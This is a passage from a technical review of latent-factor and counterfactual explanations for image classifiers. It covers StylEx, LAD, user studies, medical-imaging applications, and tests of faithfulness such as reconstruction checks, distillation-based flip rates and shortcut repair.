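| Digit (α₁, α₂) | Output | Reverse α₁ | Reverse α₂ | Reverse both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | Flips | Flips | Flips |
| (−1, 2) | 0 | Flips | No change | No change |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | No change | No change | Flips |

For the digit at (−1, 2), only thickness can change the decision. Slant has the more unusual value, so a reader who looked at the encoded values without sweeping them might wrongly pick slant. For the digit at (−1, −1), every one-factor sweep is flat, so a researcher who relied on these sweeps alone would report that neither thickness nor slant matters. The sweeps are flat for a quarter of all digits, even though both factors have substantial global scores.

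Varying the factors jointly solves the problem if there are few of them. Eight factors form 28 pairs, and a grid of 11 by 11 steps for each pair requires 3,388 images per input. StylEx has thousands of coordinates, so an exhaustive search is impossible. *Explaining in Style* therefore offers two selection strategies. "Independent" selection measures each attribute's effect on the image separately and shows the strongest ones. "Subset" selection is a greedy search that repeatedly adds the attribute with the greatest effect, given those already changed, until the decision flips.

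The greedy search relies on its first step having some effect on the classifier's output, and in the example no first step from (−1, −1) has any. Most real classifiers are less sharp, and for them recording the logit as well as the probability helps. Suppose the classifier computes p(Y = 1) = σ(5α₁) · σ(5α₂), where σ is the logistic function. Raising α₁ from −1 to 1 changes the probability from 0.00004 to 0.007, which is barely visible on a plot, but it raises the logit from −10.0 to −5.0. Raising α₂ as well brings the probability to 0.99 and the logit to 4.3.

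Shapley values can also assign credit when no single change has an effect. Before any factor is known, the expected output is 0.25. For the digit at (−1, −1), learning either factor lowers it to 0, and learning the other afterwards changes nothing. Averaging over both orders gives each factor −0.125. For the digit at (−1, 2), thickness receives −0.375 and slant +0.125. These values divide up the difference between the digit's output and the average output, but they do not identify a change that would flip the decision. For example, an applicant who improved only one of two failing properties would still be rejected.

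Both kinds of disagreement occurred with real classifiers. For one face, the five attributes with the greatest effect on a perceived-age classifier were not the ones with the greatest average effect across the dataset. For one diseased leaf, changing any one of three attributes shifted the output slightly, but changing all three together made the classifier label the leaf healthy.

### Naming what changes in a sweep

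The short name a person gives a factor can hide the fact that several things changed. The supplement to *Explaining in Style* lists "Lips Thickness & Position" as an attribute for perceived age, which explicitly names two properties. For the retinal classifier, the first attribute is "Exudates" (deposits that leak from damaged blood vessels) and the fourth is "Clustered Exudates", so two coordinates have similar names.

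People may also agree on where an image changes without agreeing on how. Five users who were asked to describe one attribute of a cat in a few words wrote that the ears lengthened, became bigger, puffed up, moved or pricked up. The researchers counted this as full agreement because all five descriptions contained the word "ears". For another attribute, all six users mentioned glasses, but some thought they grew and others thought they shrank. The researchers' own list describes a perceived-age attribute as adding or removing glasses. This kind of agreement identifies the region that changes but not the property, which is little more than a heat map would show.

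It is therefore safer to have several people independently describe every change they notice in a sweep before they see the classifier's outputs. Existing labels can also help. Lang and colleagues trained their medical classifiers to predict additional variables, such as sex and age, and checked whether an attribute also changed those predictions. For example, an attribute that appeared to thicken eyeliner raised the predicted probability that the person was female.

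Researchers have also begun to use language models for naming. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, choose the names before they look for the concepts. Their method, Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), works as follows:

1. A language model proposes 25 visible concepts for each class, such as "pointy ears" and "whiskers" for cats. A filter removes vague terms, near-duplicates and concepts that repeat the class name.
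2. CLIP, the network that matches images with captions, scores every region of an image against every concept. To direct CLIP to a region, the method draws a small red circle there. The scores form a table S, with one row per region and one column per concept.
3. The classifier's internal activations for the same regions form another table, A. LAD keeps S fixed and finds the non-negative matrix W that minimises ½‖A − SWᵀ‖². Each column of W is then the activation pattern that belongs to one named concept.
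4. For a new image, LAD keeps W fixed and calculates how much of each pattern is needed to rebuild the image's activations.

Akash and colleagues tested LAD on 500 classes of ImageNet photographs. They measured how well inserting the highest-ranked concepts restored the classifier's performance, and how much removing them reduced it. LAD scored 0.973 for insertion and 0.902 for removal. FACE, a method that finds concepts without naming them, scored 0.952 and 0.939. LAD therefore lost little on these measures by naming the concepts in advance.

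LAD needs the classifier's internal activations, so it is not a black-box method. It also has no generator, so a user sees where "pointy ears" are but not what the image would look like without them. The percentage beside each concept is the concept's share in rebuilding the activations, which can be large even if the classifier's last layer gives that concept's activation pattern no weight. Like other methods that start from named concepts, LAD cannot find an aspect outside its list. For example, a language model prompted for concepts about cats is unlikely to output a photographer's watermark.

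With a generator, a researcher can find an influential factor before naming it, then ask a vision-language model to describe the difference between the two ends of the factor's sweep. The name then cannot restrict the search, although the model may still describe the most familiar change and omit a less familiar one.

### What people learn from the explanations

*Explaining in Style* reports a user study that tested whether people can recognise attributes. Users saw two animations of the same attribute, then chose which of two further animations showed it. Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time. Users chose correctly 92 to 98 per cent of the time for StylEx's six top attributes, depending on the classifier, and 65 to 91 per cent of the time for the attributes that Wu's method selected from an ordinary generator.

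Users recognised leaf attributes from the two methods almost equally well, at 92 and 91 per cent. But in the flip test, the leaf attributes from Wu's method rarely changed the classifier's decision, while those from StylEx usually did. Since users could recognise attributes that rarely affected the classifier, the recognition task cannot measure what they learned about it.

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested that directly in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*. They generated images of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each built from eight blocks. Peeky's movable legs pointed inward and Stretchy's outward, but for some animals the position was ambiguous. In those cases colour gave the classifier additional information, because Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue. Block shape also correlated with leg position, but only where the legs already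 made the class clear. Background and posture were unrelated to the class.

Participants had to decide whether each of these five attributes was relevant to the classifier. Sixt and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of three explanations. The simplest was only a grid of 50 images, sorted into five columns by the classifier's output. The second showed counterfactuals, series of images that gradually changed from one class to the other. The third highlighted image regions that matched automatically discovered concepts. All participants had an academic degree, watched tutorial videos and answered comprehension questions. Of the 240 who completed the main study, 192 remained after the researchers excluded those who had copied answers or seriously misunderstood the task.

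| Correct answers | Sorted grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attributes | 81% | 85% | 32% |
| Leg position | 86% | 100% | 46% |
| Colour | 59% | 82% | 32% |
| Block shape | 93% | 90% | 32% |
| Background | 96% | 79% | 19% |
| Posture | 70% | 71% | 32% |

The overall difference between the grid and the counterfactuals was not statistically significant. Counterfactuals helped people find the colour bias, which was hard to see in the grid, but made them more likely to think the background was relevant. The generator had changed the background slightly in every series. Of the 21 participants who mentioned this, 12 concluded that the background was relevant and the other 9 considered the change too small to matter.

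These counterfactuals came from a classifier that was an invertible network, whose internal code can be turned back into an image. The edit moved the code along the classifier's weight vector, so legs, colour and shape changed together rather than as separate latent factors. With separate factors, a viewer could see the background change while the classifier's output stayed the same, which might prevent the mistake about the background. Sixt and colleagues did not test this.

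Their results also raise a question about what "relevant" means. Changing the background flipped the prediction for 2.6 per cent of images, bending the animal's body flipped it for 3.6 per cent, and changing the block shape, which counted as relevant, flipped it for 3.9 per cent. The researchers counted a factor as relevant if changing it moved the output in a fairly consistent direction. Block shape did, while the effects of background and posture varied from image to image. A participant who called posture relevant was wrong by this standard, even though posture flipped predictions almost as often as block shape.

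Many participants expected a relevant attribute to separate the classes without exception, and most of those who reasoned this way missed the colour bias. One wrote that colour could not matter because there were blue animals in both classes. Readers can make the same mistake with a set of sweeps if an influential factor has no effect on some of the digits, as in the example with thickness and slant. Showing the share of inputs that respond to a factor alongside the images would make such exceptions easier to interpret.

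Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict a classifier's output. Computer science and statistics students worked with a classifier of film reviews or one that predicted income from census data. In the first test, they studied 16 examples with the classifier's outputs and predicted its outputs for new examples. They then studied the original 16 again with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the second test, they predicted how a given change to an input would affect the output, before and after seeing an explanation for the original input. Correct and incorrect classifications were equally common, so students could not succeed by guessing the true label.

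Decision Boundary, one of the five explanation methods, showed a path of edits from one input to another that received the opposite output. Hase and Bansal based it on latent-space searches such as the one by Joshi and colleagues, but it used no generator. It replaced words or table values and chose the version with the fewest edits, using distances in the classifier's own latent space only to break ties. With these explanations, accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points for reviews and rose by 5.3 points for census data. Neither change was significant, and the margins of error were 13 and 10 points, so the study could have missed a useful improvement.

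In one case the method changed "bittersweet" to "sappy", "form" to "link" and "rich" to "unique". The students could hardly tell which replacement mattered, or what it implied about a different edit of the same review. A generator trained on reviews might have produced more natural sentences, so the result is weak evidence about latent-factor explanations.

Across 2,166 responses, only two results were statistically significant. LIME, which approximates the classifier with a simple linear model around one input, improved accuracy by 11 points on census data. A method that compares inputs with typical examples improved it by 10 points in the second test. With 20 comparisons, we would expect about one to be significant by chance. Students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output, but higher ratings did not predict more accurate answers. A researcher therefore can't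 show that a set of sweeps is useful by asking viewers whether they find it convincing.

### Medical images

Lang and colleagues applied StylEx to eight classifiers of retinal photographs, photographs of the outer eye and chest X-rays. A panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists viewed the top attributes, described each one and proposed reasons for its effect. The table gives a selection.

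| The classifier predicts | Change that raises its output | Interpretation by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Spokes in the lens, duller red reflection | Known signs |
| Smoking | Wider retinal veins | Known association |
| High blood pressure | Narrower retinal arteries | Known association |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Larger left side of the heart | Known sign |
| Low haemoglobin | Thicker eyeliner | Probable shortcut through sex and age |
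| Abnormal chest X-ray | Different exposure | Possible shortcut through the type of machine |
| Poorly controlled blood sugar | Paler edge of the eyelid | Possibly a gland disease linked to diabetes |
| Male sex | More visible vessels behind the retina | Opposite of earlier findings |

The known signs test the method, because the panel could judge them without relying on the classifier. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, who are also more likely to wear eyeliner, so make-up could help the classifier without revealing anything about blood. The panel advised correcting this before anyone used the classifier. For the X-rays, the panel suspected that hospitals use portable machines for sicker patients and that these produce more variable exposure. The paper links abnormality to underexposure in the abstract but to overexposure in the results.

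The panel's interpretations are hypotheses. Lang and colleagues compared them with the medical literature and looked at the composition of the datasets, but did not test them in new studies. Six of the authors took part in the panel sessions. Only one clinical specialist interpreted each type of image, so there was no second reading to compare. Lang and colleagues wanted classifiers with an AUC (the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one) of roughly 0.8 or more, but those for smoking and blood sugar reached only 0.71 and 0.70. The attributes found for these two classifiers may explain the classifiers while revealing little about the conditions.

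A panel can easily fit a reason to a result. For example, in a classifier that predicted whether a patient was Black, a higher collarbone in the X-ray lowered the predicted probability. This position is typical of portable X-rays taken at the bedside. The panel would have expected those to include more Black patients, who have higher hospitalisation rates, so a higher collarbone should have raised the probability. The panel pointed out that White patients were overrepresented among the bedside images in this dataset, which could explain the reversal, and also considered differences in spinal curvature. The researchers did not test a prediction from either explanation.

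For some attributes, the experts could see that the image changed but could not describe or explain the change. Lang and colleagues also expect StylEx to have difficulty with dermatology photographs, where background, lighting and camera angle vary widely. They cite a 2023 study by DeGrave and others as an example of methods that change an image's class without separating individual attributes. In that study, physicians used generated images to examine medical classifiers.

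Researchers also want separate factors in embryo selection. Rotem, Schwartz and colleagues present DISCOVER in *Visual interpretability of image-based classification models by generative latent space disentanglement*. This generative model learns disentangled features to reveal which visual properties drive an image classifier, and they apply it to in vitro fertilisation. The review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Assisted Reproductive Technology* describes an approach that makes the prediction itself from the latent factors of a blastocyst, an embryo about five days old. Editing one factor shows how the score would change if one trait of the embryo improved. This design avoids the risk that the generator omits something the classifier uses, but it cannot explain a classifier that a clinic already has.

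In *ICAM*, Bass, da Silva and colleagues (2020) made the same trade-off for brain scans. Their model separates the features that distinguish two classes from everything else and uses only those features to classify scans. To explain a decision, it generates the scan as it would look in the other class and subtracts the original. To test these difference maps, Bass and colleagues added artificial lesions to healthy scans, so they knew exactly which pixels should differ. The classifier was 95 per cent accurate. The maps' correlation with the true lesion locations was 0.44 when the model removed lesions and 0.33 when it added them, compared with 0.38 and 0.27 for an earlier translation method with a latent space of the same size. The lower scores for added lesions are understandable, because the model can place a plausible lesion somewhere other than where the researchers put theirs.

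## Testing whether the explanation is faithful to the classifier

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the classifier depends on. It can fail by naming an aspect of the input that the classifier ignores, or by leaving out one that the classifier uses. Most tests detect only one of these errors, so a researcher has to run several.

*Looking in the mirror* (2025) describes a faithful counterfactual as one consistent with the internal features and class boundaries the classifier has learned. Someone who can only query the classifier cannot see those features and has to judge faithfulness from the outputs.

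### Properties that can be mistaken for faithfulness

An edit can change a classifier's decision without faithfully explaining the classifier. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) gives an example in which three methods each edit a handwritten 9 until a classifier labels it 7. One result looks like an adversarial example, an image whose changes mean nothing to a person but still switch the output. Another, found by searching a generator's latent space, looks more plausible, but its appearance depends on the generator as well as the classifier. All three edits change the label, so the label change alone cannot show which one best explains the classifier.

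A realistic edit is not necessarily faithful to the classifier, because it can hide a shortcut that a crude edit exposes. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that a poor image that correctly reveals the features in use is more useful than a good image that does not. Disentanglement does not guarantee faithfulness either. A factor that changes only slant is perfectly disentangled, but it explains nothing about a classifier that ignores slant.

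Explanations can also persuade people without helping them find errors. *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (2021) presents a method that animates a chest X-ray by shifting its latent code so that a classifier's prediction rises and falls. Two radiologists rated 240 predictions, half of them wrong. Compared with heat maps, the animations raised the radiologists' confidence in correct predictions by 0.15 points on a five-point scale but did not lower their confidence in wrong ones.

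Standard evaluations can omit faithfulness. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 14 counterfactual methods and 18 datasets, mostly tabular. Its scores measure whether an edit reaches the target, how far it moves the input, how many features it changes and how plausible the result is. A method could do well on all four without revealing what the classifier usually relies on.

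### The reconstruction check

A sweep can reveal a dependence only if the generator draws the aspect concerned. The first test is therefore to find out whether the generator has lost anything that the classifier uses:

1. Encode and decode every image in a test set without changing any factor.
2. Query the classifier on the originals and on the reconstructions.
3. Record how often the predicted class changes and how far each probability moves, separately for each class and each known group.

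A hypothetical chest X-ray classifier outputs a disease probability of 0.9 if an image contains a faint four-by-four-pixel mark left by one type of scanner, and 0.1 if it doesn't. The mark appears in 100 of 1,000 test images. The generator reproduces lungs, heart and ribs but drops the mark. The classifier therefore outputs 0.1 throughout every sweep, even one that starts from a marked X-ray, and every factor has an information flow of zero. A researcher who looked only at the sweeps would find no aspect that matters, but the reconstruction check would reveal the problem.

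| X-rays | Number | Mean output on originals | Mean output on reconstructions | Class changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the mark | 100 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 100% |
| Without the mark | 900 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0% |
| All | 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 10% |

The overall mean falls by only 0.08, so the individual changes are more informative. The researcher can subtract each reconstruction from its original for the 100 X-rays that changed class. The differences contain all the detail lost in reconstruction, but the mark would appear in every one. Pasting the mark into unmarked X-rays and querying the classifier again would confirm that the classifier depends on it.

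*Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* reports a check of this kind for three real chest X-ray classifiers and one autoencoder, with 500 images for each combination of classifier, finding and label. On average, the predicted probability fell by 0.12 for images with the finding and by 0.04 for images without it. For an enlarged heart, one classifier's mean output on positive images fell from 0.60 to 0.57, while another's fell from 0.70 to 0.50. Both were tested with the same autoencoder, so the second classifier was probably more sensitive to the detail the autoencoder removed. A generator may therefore pass the check for one classifier and fail it for another.

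For fluid around the lungs, the second classifier's mean output on positive images fell from 0.54 to 0.32, below the decision threshold of 0.5. Many sweeps would then start on the wrong side of the threshold for the decision they were supposed to explain. Individual outputs may have changed by more than these averages show, because increases and decreases cancel.

### Why generators omit details

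An autoencoder's training objective weighs a detail by its effect on the pixels, regardless of its effect on the classifier. In the invented example, let the mark differ from the background by 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. If the code doesn't record whether an X-ray has the mark, the decoder's best option is to draw a trace with a tenth of the mark's strength in every image. The expected squared error over the 16 pixels is then

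16 · 0.3² · 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.13.

For a variational autoencoder that assumes pixel noise with a variance of 1, this error adds half that amount to the loss, about 0.065 nats per image. Encoding whether the mark is present would increase the divergence from the prior by at least 0.325 nats, the entropy of the mark's presence, so training leaves the mark out. If the assumed variance were 0.1, the error would add 0.65 nats, and training would favor recording the mark. Whether the explanation can reveal the shortcut therefore depends on the assumed noise variance, which is unrelated to the classifier.

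An adversarial generator can also omit the scanner mark because an X-ray without one looks real, so the discriminator has little basis for rejecting it. The choices of the people who train the generator matter too. *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* acknowledges that its autoencoder may represent some findings less well because the researchers tuned its size to others.

### What a residual term can repair

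One remedy is to add back what the generator loses. If E is the encoder and G the generator, the residual of an image x is

r = x − G(E(x)).

The researcher adds r to every image in the sweep, so an edited code z′ produces the image G(z′) + r. When the factors are unchanged, this is the original image, so each sweep starts from the classifier's actual output. Sweeps of a marked X-ray would now give a classifier output of 0.9 instead of 0.1.

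They would still be flat, because the residual, and therefore the mark, stays the same throughout the sweep. If a factor enlarges the heart, the residual still contains the fine detail of the old outline, and the classifier may respond to the resulting double edge. Adding the residual also makes the reconstruction exact, so the check can no longer fail. The researcher should run the check without the residual first.

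Another test is to exchange residuals between images. Moving the residual of a marked X-ray to an unmarked one would raise the output from 0.1 to 0.9. This would suggest that the classifier uses something outside the factors, although mismatched detail could also change the output. Redrawing the noise map of a diffusion autoencoder serves the same purpose.

Passing the reconstruction check does not prove that the relevant detail survived. A generator trained to preserve the classifier's output, like StylEx's, could pass by adding a faint pattern that affects the classifier the same way the lost detail did. The check also cannot detect a factor that mixes two aspects, or an aspect that none of the test images contain.

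### Removing one factor at a time

The next test is to randomise one factor and count how often the classifier's predicted class changes. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues randomised factors in this way on clothing images, but measured accuracy. Counting changes is a better test of faithfulness because an explanation should also cover the classifier's mistakes.

The count needs a yardstick, because a random draw often leaves the class unchanged. Suppose that one factor alone determines the class and that p_c is the share of images in class c. The class after randomisation is then an independent draw, so it differs from the original class with probability

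1 − Σ p_c².

Two randomly chosen images receive different predictions 50 per cent of the time if the classifier predicts two classes equally often, but only 18 per cent of the time if it predicts one of them for 90 per cent of images. If the factors are independent, resampling a single factor cannot change predictions more often than this. In the second case, a factor that changes 15 per cent of predictions may therefore look minor even though it accounts for most of the classifier's behaviour.

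Removing a factor can fail to show that the classifier depends on it if another factor has the same effect. Suppose a classifier flags every X-ray that has a scanner mark or a bright border, and the two always occur together. Erasing either one from a flagged image doesn't change the decision because the other is still there. Only erasing both reverses it. Adding either one to an unflagged image would also reveal the dependence, so it helps to test factors in pairs and to try adding them as well as removing them.

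The same problem can arise inside the code. Bender and Morik, who developed the diffusion autoencoder DiDAE, studied linear classifiers that take their input from a large frozen network. They compared two ways of removing a shortcut. Projection deletes the shortcut's direction from every code, and the other method retrains the classifier with images in which DiDAE has edited the shortcut. They averaged accuracy over groups of images where the shortcut works and groups where it doesn't.

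| Correction | Brightness of a square | Blond hair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | 55.0% |
| Projection | 87.6% | 66.8% |
| Retraining with edited images | 92.4% | 72.3% |

Bender and Morik attribute the difference to redundancy. Large networks often store the same information along several perpendicular directions, so deleting one leaves the others intact, while editing the image changes them all. They add that projection can delete useful information if the direction also contains part of the aspect that defines the class. In a removal test, leftover copies make a factor look less important than it is, while a mixed direction makes the named aspect look more important.

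Randomising factors can also produce combinations that never occur in the data, and the classifier's output may change because these look unnatural. Randomising a factor identified as irrelevant in the explanation gives a rough baseline for this effect. But the same generator produces all these edits, so removing factors this way cannot reveal anything that the generator leaves out.

### Planted truth

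Nobody knows what most classifiers truly depend on, so researchers build known dependences into a classifier and check whether the explanation method finds them. Ghandeharioun and colleagues did this for DISSECT, their method with several paths. Their first test used the classifier that accepts red objects or cyan floors. It learned this rule without error on 3D Shapes, a set of 480,000 synthetic images that vary in six known properties.

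For rejected images, DISSECT found both dependences, while Progressive Exaggeration, the single-path method by Singla and colleagues, found only one. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues gave that method a second path, both paths changed the same colour. Because the rest of the design is similar, this comparison isolates the effect of DISSECT's extra network, which predicts which concept changed.

The second test used SynthDerm, which contains more than 2,600 synthetic images of skin lesions. A lesion counted as melanoma if it was asymmetrical, had a jagged border, contained several colours or did not fit in a 40-by-40-pixel square. Surgical markings were not part of this rule, but they appeared more often on melanomas, as they do in real photographs. DISSECT's concepts included asymmetry, jagged borders, uneven colour and surgical markings. The main results do not list size, the fourth part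 of the rule.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues scored the methods on five properties:

- Importance measures how closely the classifier's output follows the requested one. One of its scores is the share of edited images that the classifier assigns to the requested class.
- Realism is the difficulty of telling generated images from real ones. A network trained to do so should be correct only half the time, and the Fréchet Inception Distance should be low.
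- Distinctness is how often another network, trained afterward, recognises which concept changed.
- Substitutability is the accuracy on real images of a new classifier trained only on generated ones.
- Stability is how little the edited images change when the researchers add noise to the originals.

The table compares DISSECT with both versions of Progressive Exaggeration and with CSVAE, a variational autoencoder that reserves part of its latent code for features related to a label.

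| Measure | CSVAE | Progressive Exaggeration | Same, several paths | DISSECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes: requested class reached | 64.6% | 98.4% | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Shapes: accuracy of the real-or-generated test | 100% | 50.1% | 49.3% | 49.3% |
| Shapes: concepts recognised | 87.2% | – | 30.3% | 100% |
| Shapes: substitutability | 47.0% | 99.2% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Shapes: change under noise | 19.5 | 0.134 | 0.128 | 0.102 |
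| Lesions: requested class reached | 86.7% | 80.7% | 95.3% | 97.8% |
| Lesions: Fréchet Inception Distance | 52.6 | 23.8 | 24.3 | 27.5 |
| Lesions: concepts recognised | 0% | – | 0.7% | 74.6% |
| Lesions: substitutability | 29.9% | 74.4% | 74.3% | 81.0% |
| Lesions: change under noise | 2.318 | 0.111 | 0.239 | 0.338 |

DISSECT's clearest advantage is distinctness. The paper describes the method as consistently best in all categories on the lesions, but Progressive Exaggeration produced more realistic and more stable images there.

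Another baseline, a modified β-TCVAE, learned factors that were disentangled but useless as an explanation of the classifier. On the shapes, the recognition network identified every concept correctly, yet none of the edits that should have made the classifier accept an image did so.

None of the five measures compares the concepts with the planted rule. Ghandeharioun and colleagues made that comparison by looking at the images. Because the true properties are known in synthetic data, a researcher could instead train a network to measure each property and record how much each concept changes it. This would also have measured how much one concept mixed surgical markings with colour.

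A classifier may not learn a shortcut planted in its training data. Goyal and colleagues planted coloured bars, for example, but their network learned to ignore colour. The rule for the shapes avoids this uncertainty because the classifier followed it perfectly. For the lesions, a researcher could test whether the classifier uses the markings by rendering the same lesion with and without them and querying the classifier on both images.

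The opposite control is to destroy what the classifier has learned, which *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* does by resetting a network's layers to random weights one after another, beginning at the output. An explanation that stays the same does not depend on what the classifier learned. Maps of the pixels changed by the X-ray animations lost their resemblance to the originals faster than three kinds of gradient-based heat map did. Passing this test is only a minimum requirement, because an explanation can depend on the classifier and still be wrong about it.

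Tests that use planted dependences favour the ones people can think of and build, so a method that finds red objects and surgical markings may still miss a subtle texture in real photographs.

### Flip rates and adversarial changes

A method can achieve a high flip rate by exploiting local quirks of the classifier. Restricting the edits to realistic images does not prevent this because, as Bender and colleagues point out, the classifier's output can also vary erratically among realistic images.

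To detect such edits, they train a second network to reproduce the classifier's outputs, a process called distillation. The copy starts from different random weights. An edit that exploits a quirk of the original weights should have no effect on the copy, while an edit that changes an aspect in general use should flip both networks. In their 2025 experiments, they report

non-adversarial rate = flips that hold in the copy / all flips.

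Bender and Morik use a different denominator:

non-adversarial flip rate = flips that hold in the copy / all attempts.

The difference can be large. In the 2025 experiments, the diffusion method ACE flipped the classifier's prediction for only 3.4 per cent of the synthetic Square images, but every flip also held in the copy. Its non-adversarial rate was therefore 100 per cent, although it failed to explain almost all of the images.

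Bender and colleagues also added a copyright tag to photographs of faces so that it correlated with smiling. DiME, another diffusion method, flipped 88.5 per cent of the decisions, but only 12.4 per cent of those flips, or about 11 per cent of all attempts, held in a distilled copy of the classifier. Bender and colleagues' own method, the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), flipped 94 per cent, and all of its flips held. But the test suits SCE, because SCE searches for its edits on a smoothed, distilled copy of the classifier and the metric checks them on another distilled copy. The other methods search on the original classifier.

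A second measure in the same experiments, the dominant rate, is closer to a test of faithfulness because it checks the edits against a shortcut deliberately built into the data. In the Square data, the task is to classify the brightness of a small square, but the background brightness correlates with it and the classifier learns to rely mainly on the background. The dominant rate is how often the edits change this dominant feature, divided by how often it really dominates, and the ideal value is 100 per cent. SCE scored 104 per cent, ACE 37 and FastDiME 7. DiME scored 0 even though it had flipped 32 per cent of the decisions, so someone who studied its edits would not have discovered that the classifier relied on the background.

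### The 2026 comparison

Bender and Morik compared DiDAE with these four methods on the Square data and on a hair-colour task with celebrity photographs. The shortcut agreed with the label in 98 per cent of the training images. It was the background for the squares and gender for hair colour, because few of the blond people were men. Each cell of the table gives the non-adversarial flip rate, followed by the gain, which is the percentage of the gap to perfect accuracy that closed after the researchers retrained the classifier with the edited images.

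| Method | Square, ordinary network | Hair colour, ordinary network | Square, linear classifier on a frozen network | Hair colour, linear classifier on a frozen network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 6.0 / 0.0 | 20.0 / 18.3 | 6.0 / 0.0 | 10.5 / 24.4 |
| ACE | 0.0 / 0.0 | 26.5 / 19.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 11.5 / 31.5 |
| FastDiME | 6.5 / 8.8 | 12.0 / −5.6 | 5.0 / 0.0 | 11.5 / 23.8 |
| SCE | 36.0 / 88.8 | 92.0 / 23.4 | – | – |
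| DiDAE (for Square, directions fitted to labels) | 17.5 / 82.6 | 42.0 / 20.4 | 22.5 / 70.4 | 49.0 / 38.5 |
| DiDAE, directions found without labels | 17.5 / 75.7 | – | 10.0 / 74.4 | – |

DiDAE did better than DiME, ACE and FastDiME in every column, but worse than SCE on both ordinary networks. The paper calls SCE's lead slight, but SCE's non-adversarial flip rate was about twice DiDAE's on both datasets. SCE has no results for the frozen networks because it cannot distil them as its search requires.

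On the Square data, DiDAE also had an encoder trained on the four true properties, an advantage that an auditor of a real classifier would not have. Even so, fewer than one in five edits to the ordinary network's inputs flipped the predictions of both the classifier and its copy.

Bender and Morik call the second network a ground-truth oracle in their definition, but it is another classifier distilled from the first. This makes it better for testing faithfulness. A network that recognised the true class would reject an edit that flips the classifier by changing only the background, even though that edit reveals that the classifier uses the background as a shortcut.

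A copy of the classifier has its own errors. If it did not learn a rare dependence, such as the one on the scanner mark, the metric would count a faithful edit as adversarial. If it learned a quirk from the classifier's outputs, the metric could count an adversarial edit as faithful. Non-adversarial flip rates also vary with the setup, so they can rank methods within one experiment but are not fixed properties of a method. The 2025 experiments imply a rate of 96 per cent for SCE on the Square data, compared with 36 per cent in 2026. For DiME on hair colour, the figures are 59 and 20 per cent.

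An edit can also be faithful even if it changes the classifier's label without changing the true class. Cao and colleagues consider a counterfactual unreliable if the classifier labels it 6 but it lacks key features of a 6. Such an image is still accurate evidence of what the classifier accepts as a 6, provided the change in label is not a quirk.

### Repair as evidence

If an explanation has correctly identified a shortcut, removing that shortcut should make the classifier more accurate wherever the shortcut is misleading. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, use counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) to make such repairs:

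1. Edit a training image so that the classifier's decision flips.
2. Ask a teacher whether the feature that defines the class has changed.
3. If it has not, add the edited image to the training data with its original label.
4. Retrain the classifier, and repeat.

Suppose an edit turns a blond woman into a blond man and the classifier's prediction changes from "blond" to "not blond". The hair is still blond, so the teacher keeps the label "blond", and the new image fills a gap in the training data. The teacher can be a person, a network trained on data without the shortcut, or a program that uses a mask of the relevant region to check where the image was edited.

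Ordinary test accuracy would not reveal the improvement, because the test data usually contain the same shortcut. If the background matches the label in 98 per cent of the images, a classifier that uses only the background is 98 per cent accurate. Bender and Morik therefore divide the images into four groups, one for each combination of class and shortcut, and average the accuracy over the groups. The background classifier gets two groups entirely right and two wrong, so its average accuracy is 50 per cent.

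CFKD with DiDAE's edits raised the ordinary network's score on the Square data from 51.1 to 91.9 per cent. Two methods that suppress the shortcut inside the network each reached 78.6 per cent. Group DRO and DFR, which rebalance the training groups, reached 61.3 and 52.1 per cent. For hair colour, CFKD raised the score only from 74.3 to 78.3 per cent, just above DFR's 77.5. That increase closes about 16 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, but the comparison of methods lists the gain as 20.4 per cent.

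*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compares five repair methods when training images are few and shortcuts are very strong. CFKD improved classifiers most consistently, but Delzer and Bender had both worked on CFKD, so this is not independent confirmation. They also found that settings could not be chosen reliably because the validation data contained too few examples in which the shortcut fails. This shortage makes it hard to measure whether a repair has worked.

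CFKD avoids this shortage by using feedback accuracy to choose among retrained classifiers. Feedback accuracy is the share of new counterfactuals in which the teacher finds that the defining feature changed. But this score depends on the same method that produced the explanation. If the generator cannot depict a second shortcut, no counterfactual will show it, and feedback accuracy can be high while the classifier still relies on that shortcut.

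Better accuracy is indirect evidence of faithfulness because retraining can help for unrelated reasons. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, found a clear case of this in networks that answer questions about pictures. These networks often guess from the wording of the question. Two repair methods, HINT and SCR, trained them to respond to the image regions that people had marked as relevant, and accuracy rose on a test set where the usual guesses fail. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan repeated the training with the wrong regions.

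| Regions used for the repair | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant regions | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random regions, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |

Using the relevant regions made no significant difference. Accuracy on the training set fell from 84.0 per cent to between 69.6 and 75.9 per cent, and Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the methods worked by weakening what the network had memorised about typical answers. With a simple penalty that pushed every answer's score toward zero and used no regions, the network reached 48.9 per cent accuracy on the test set.

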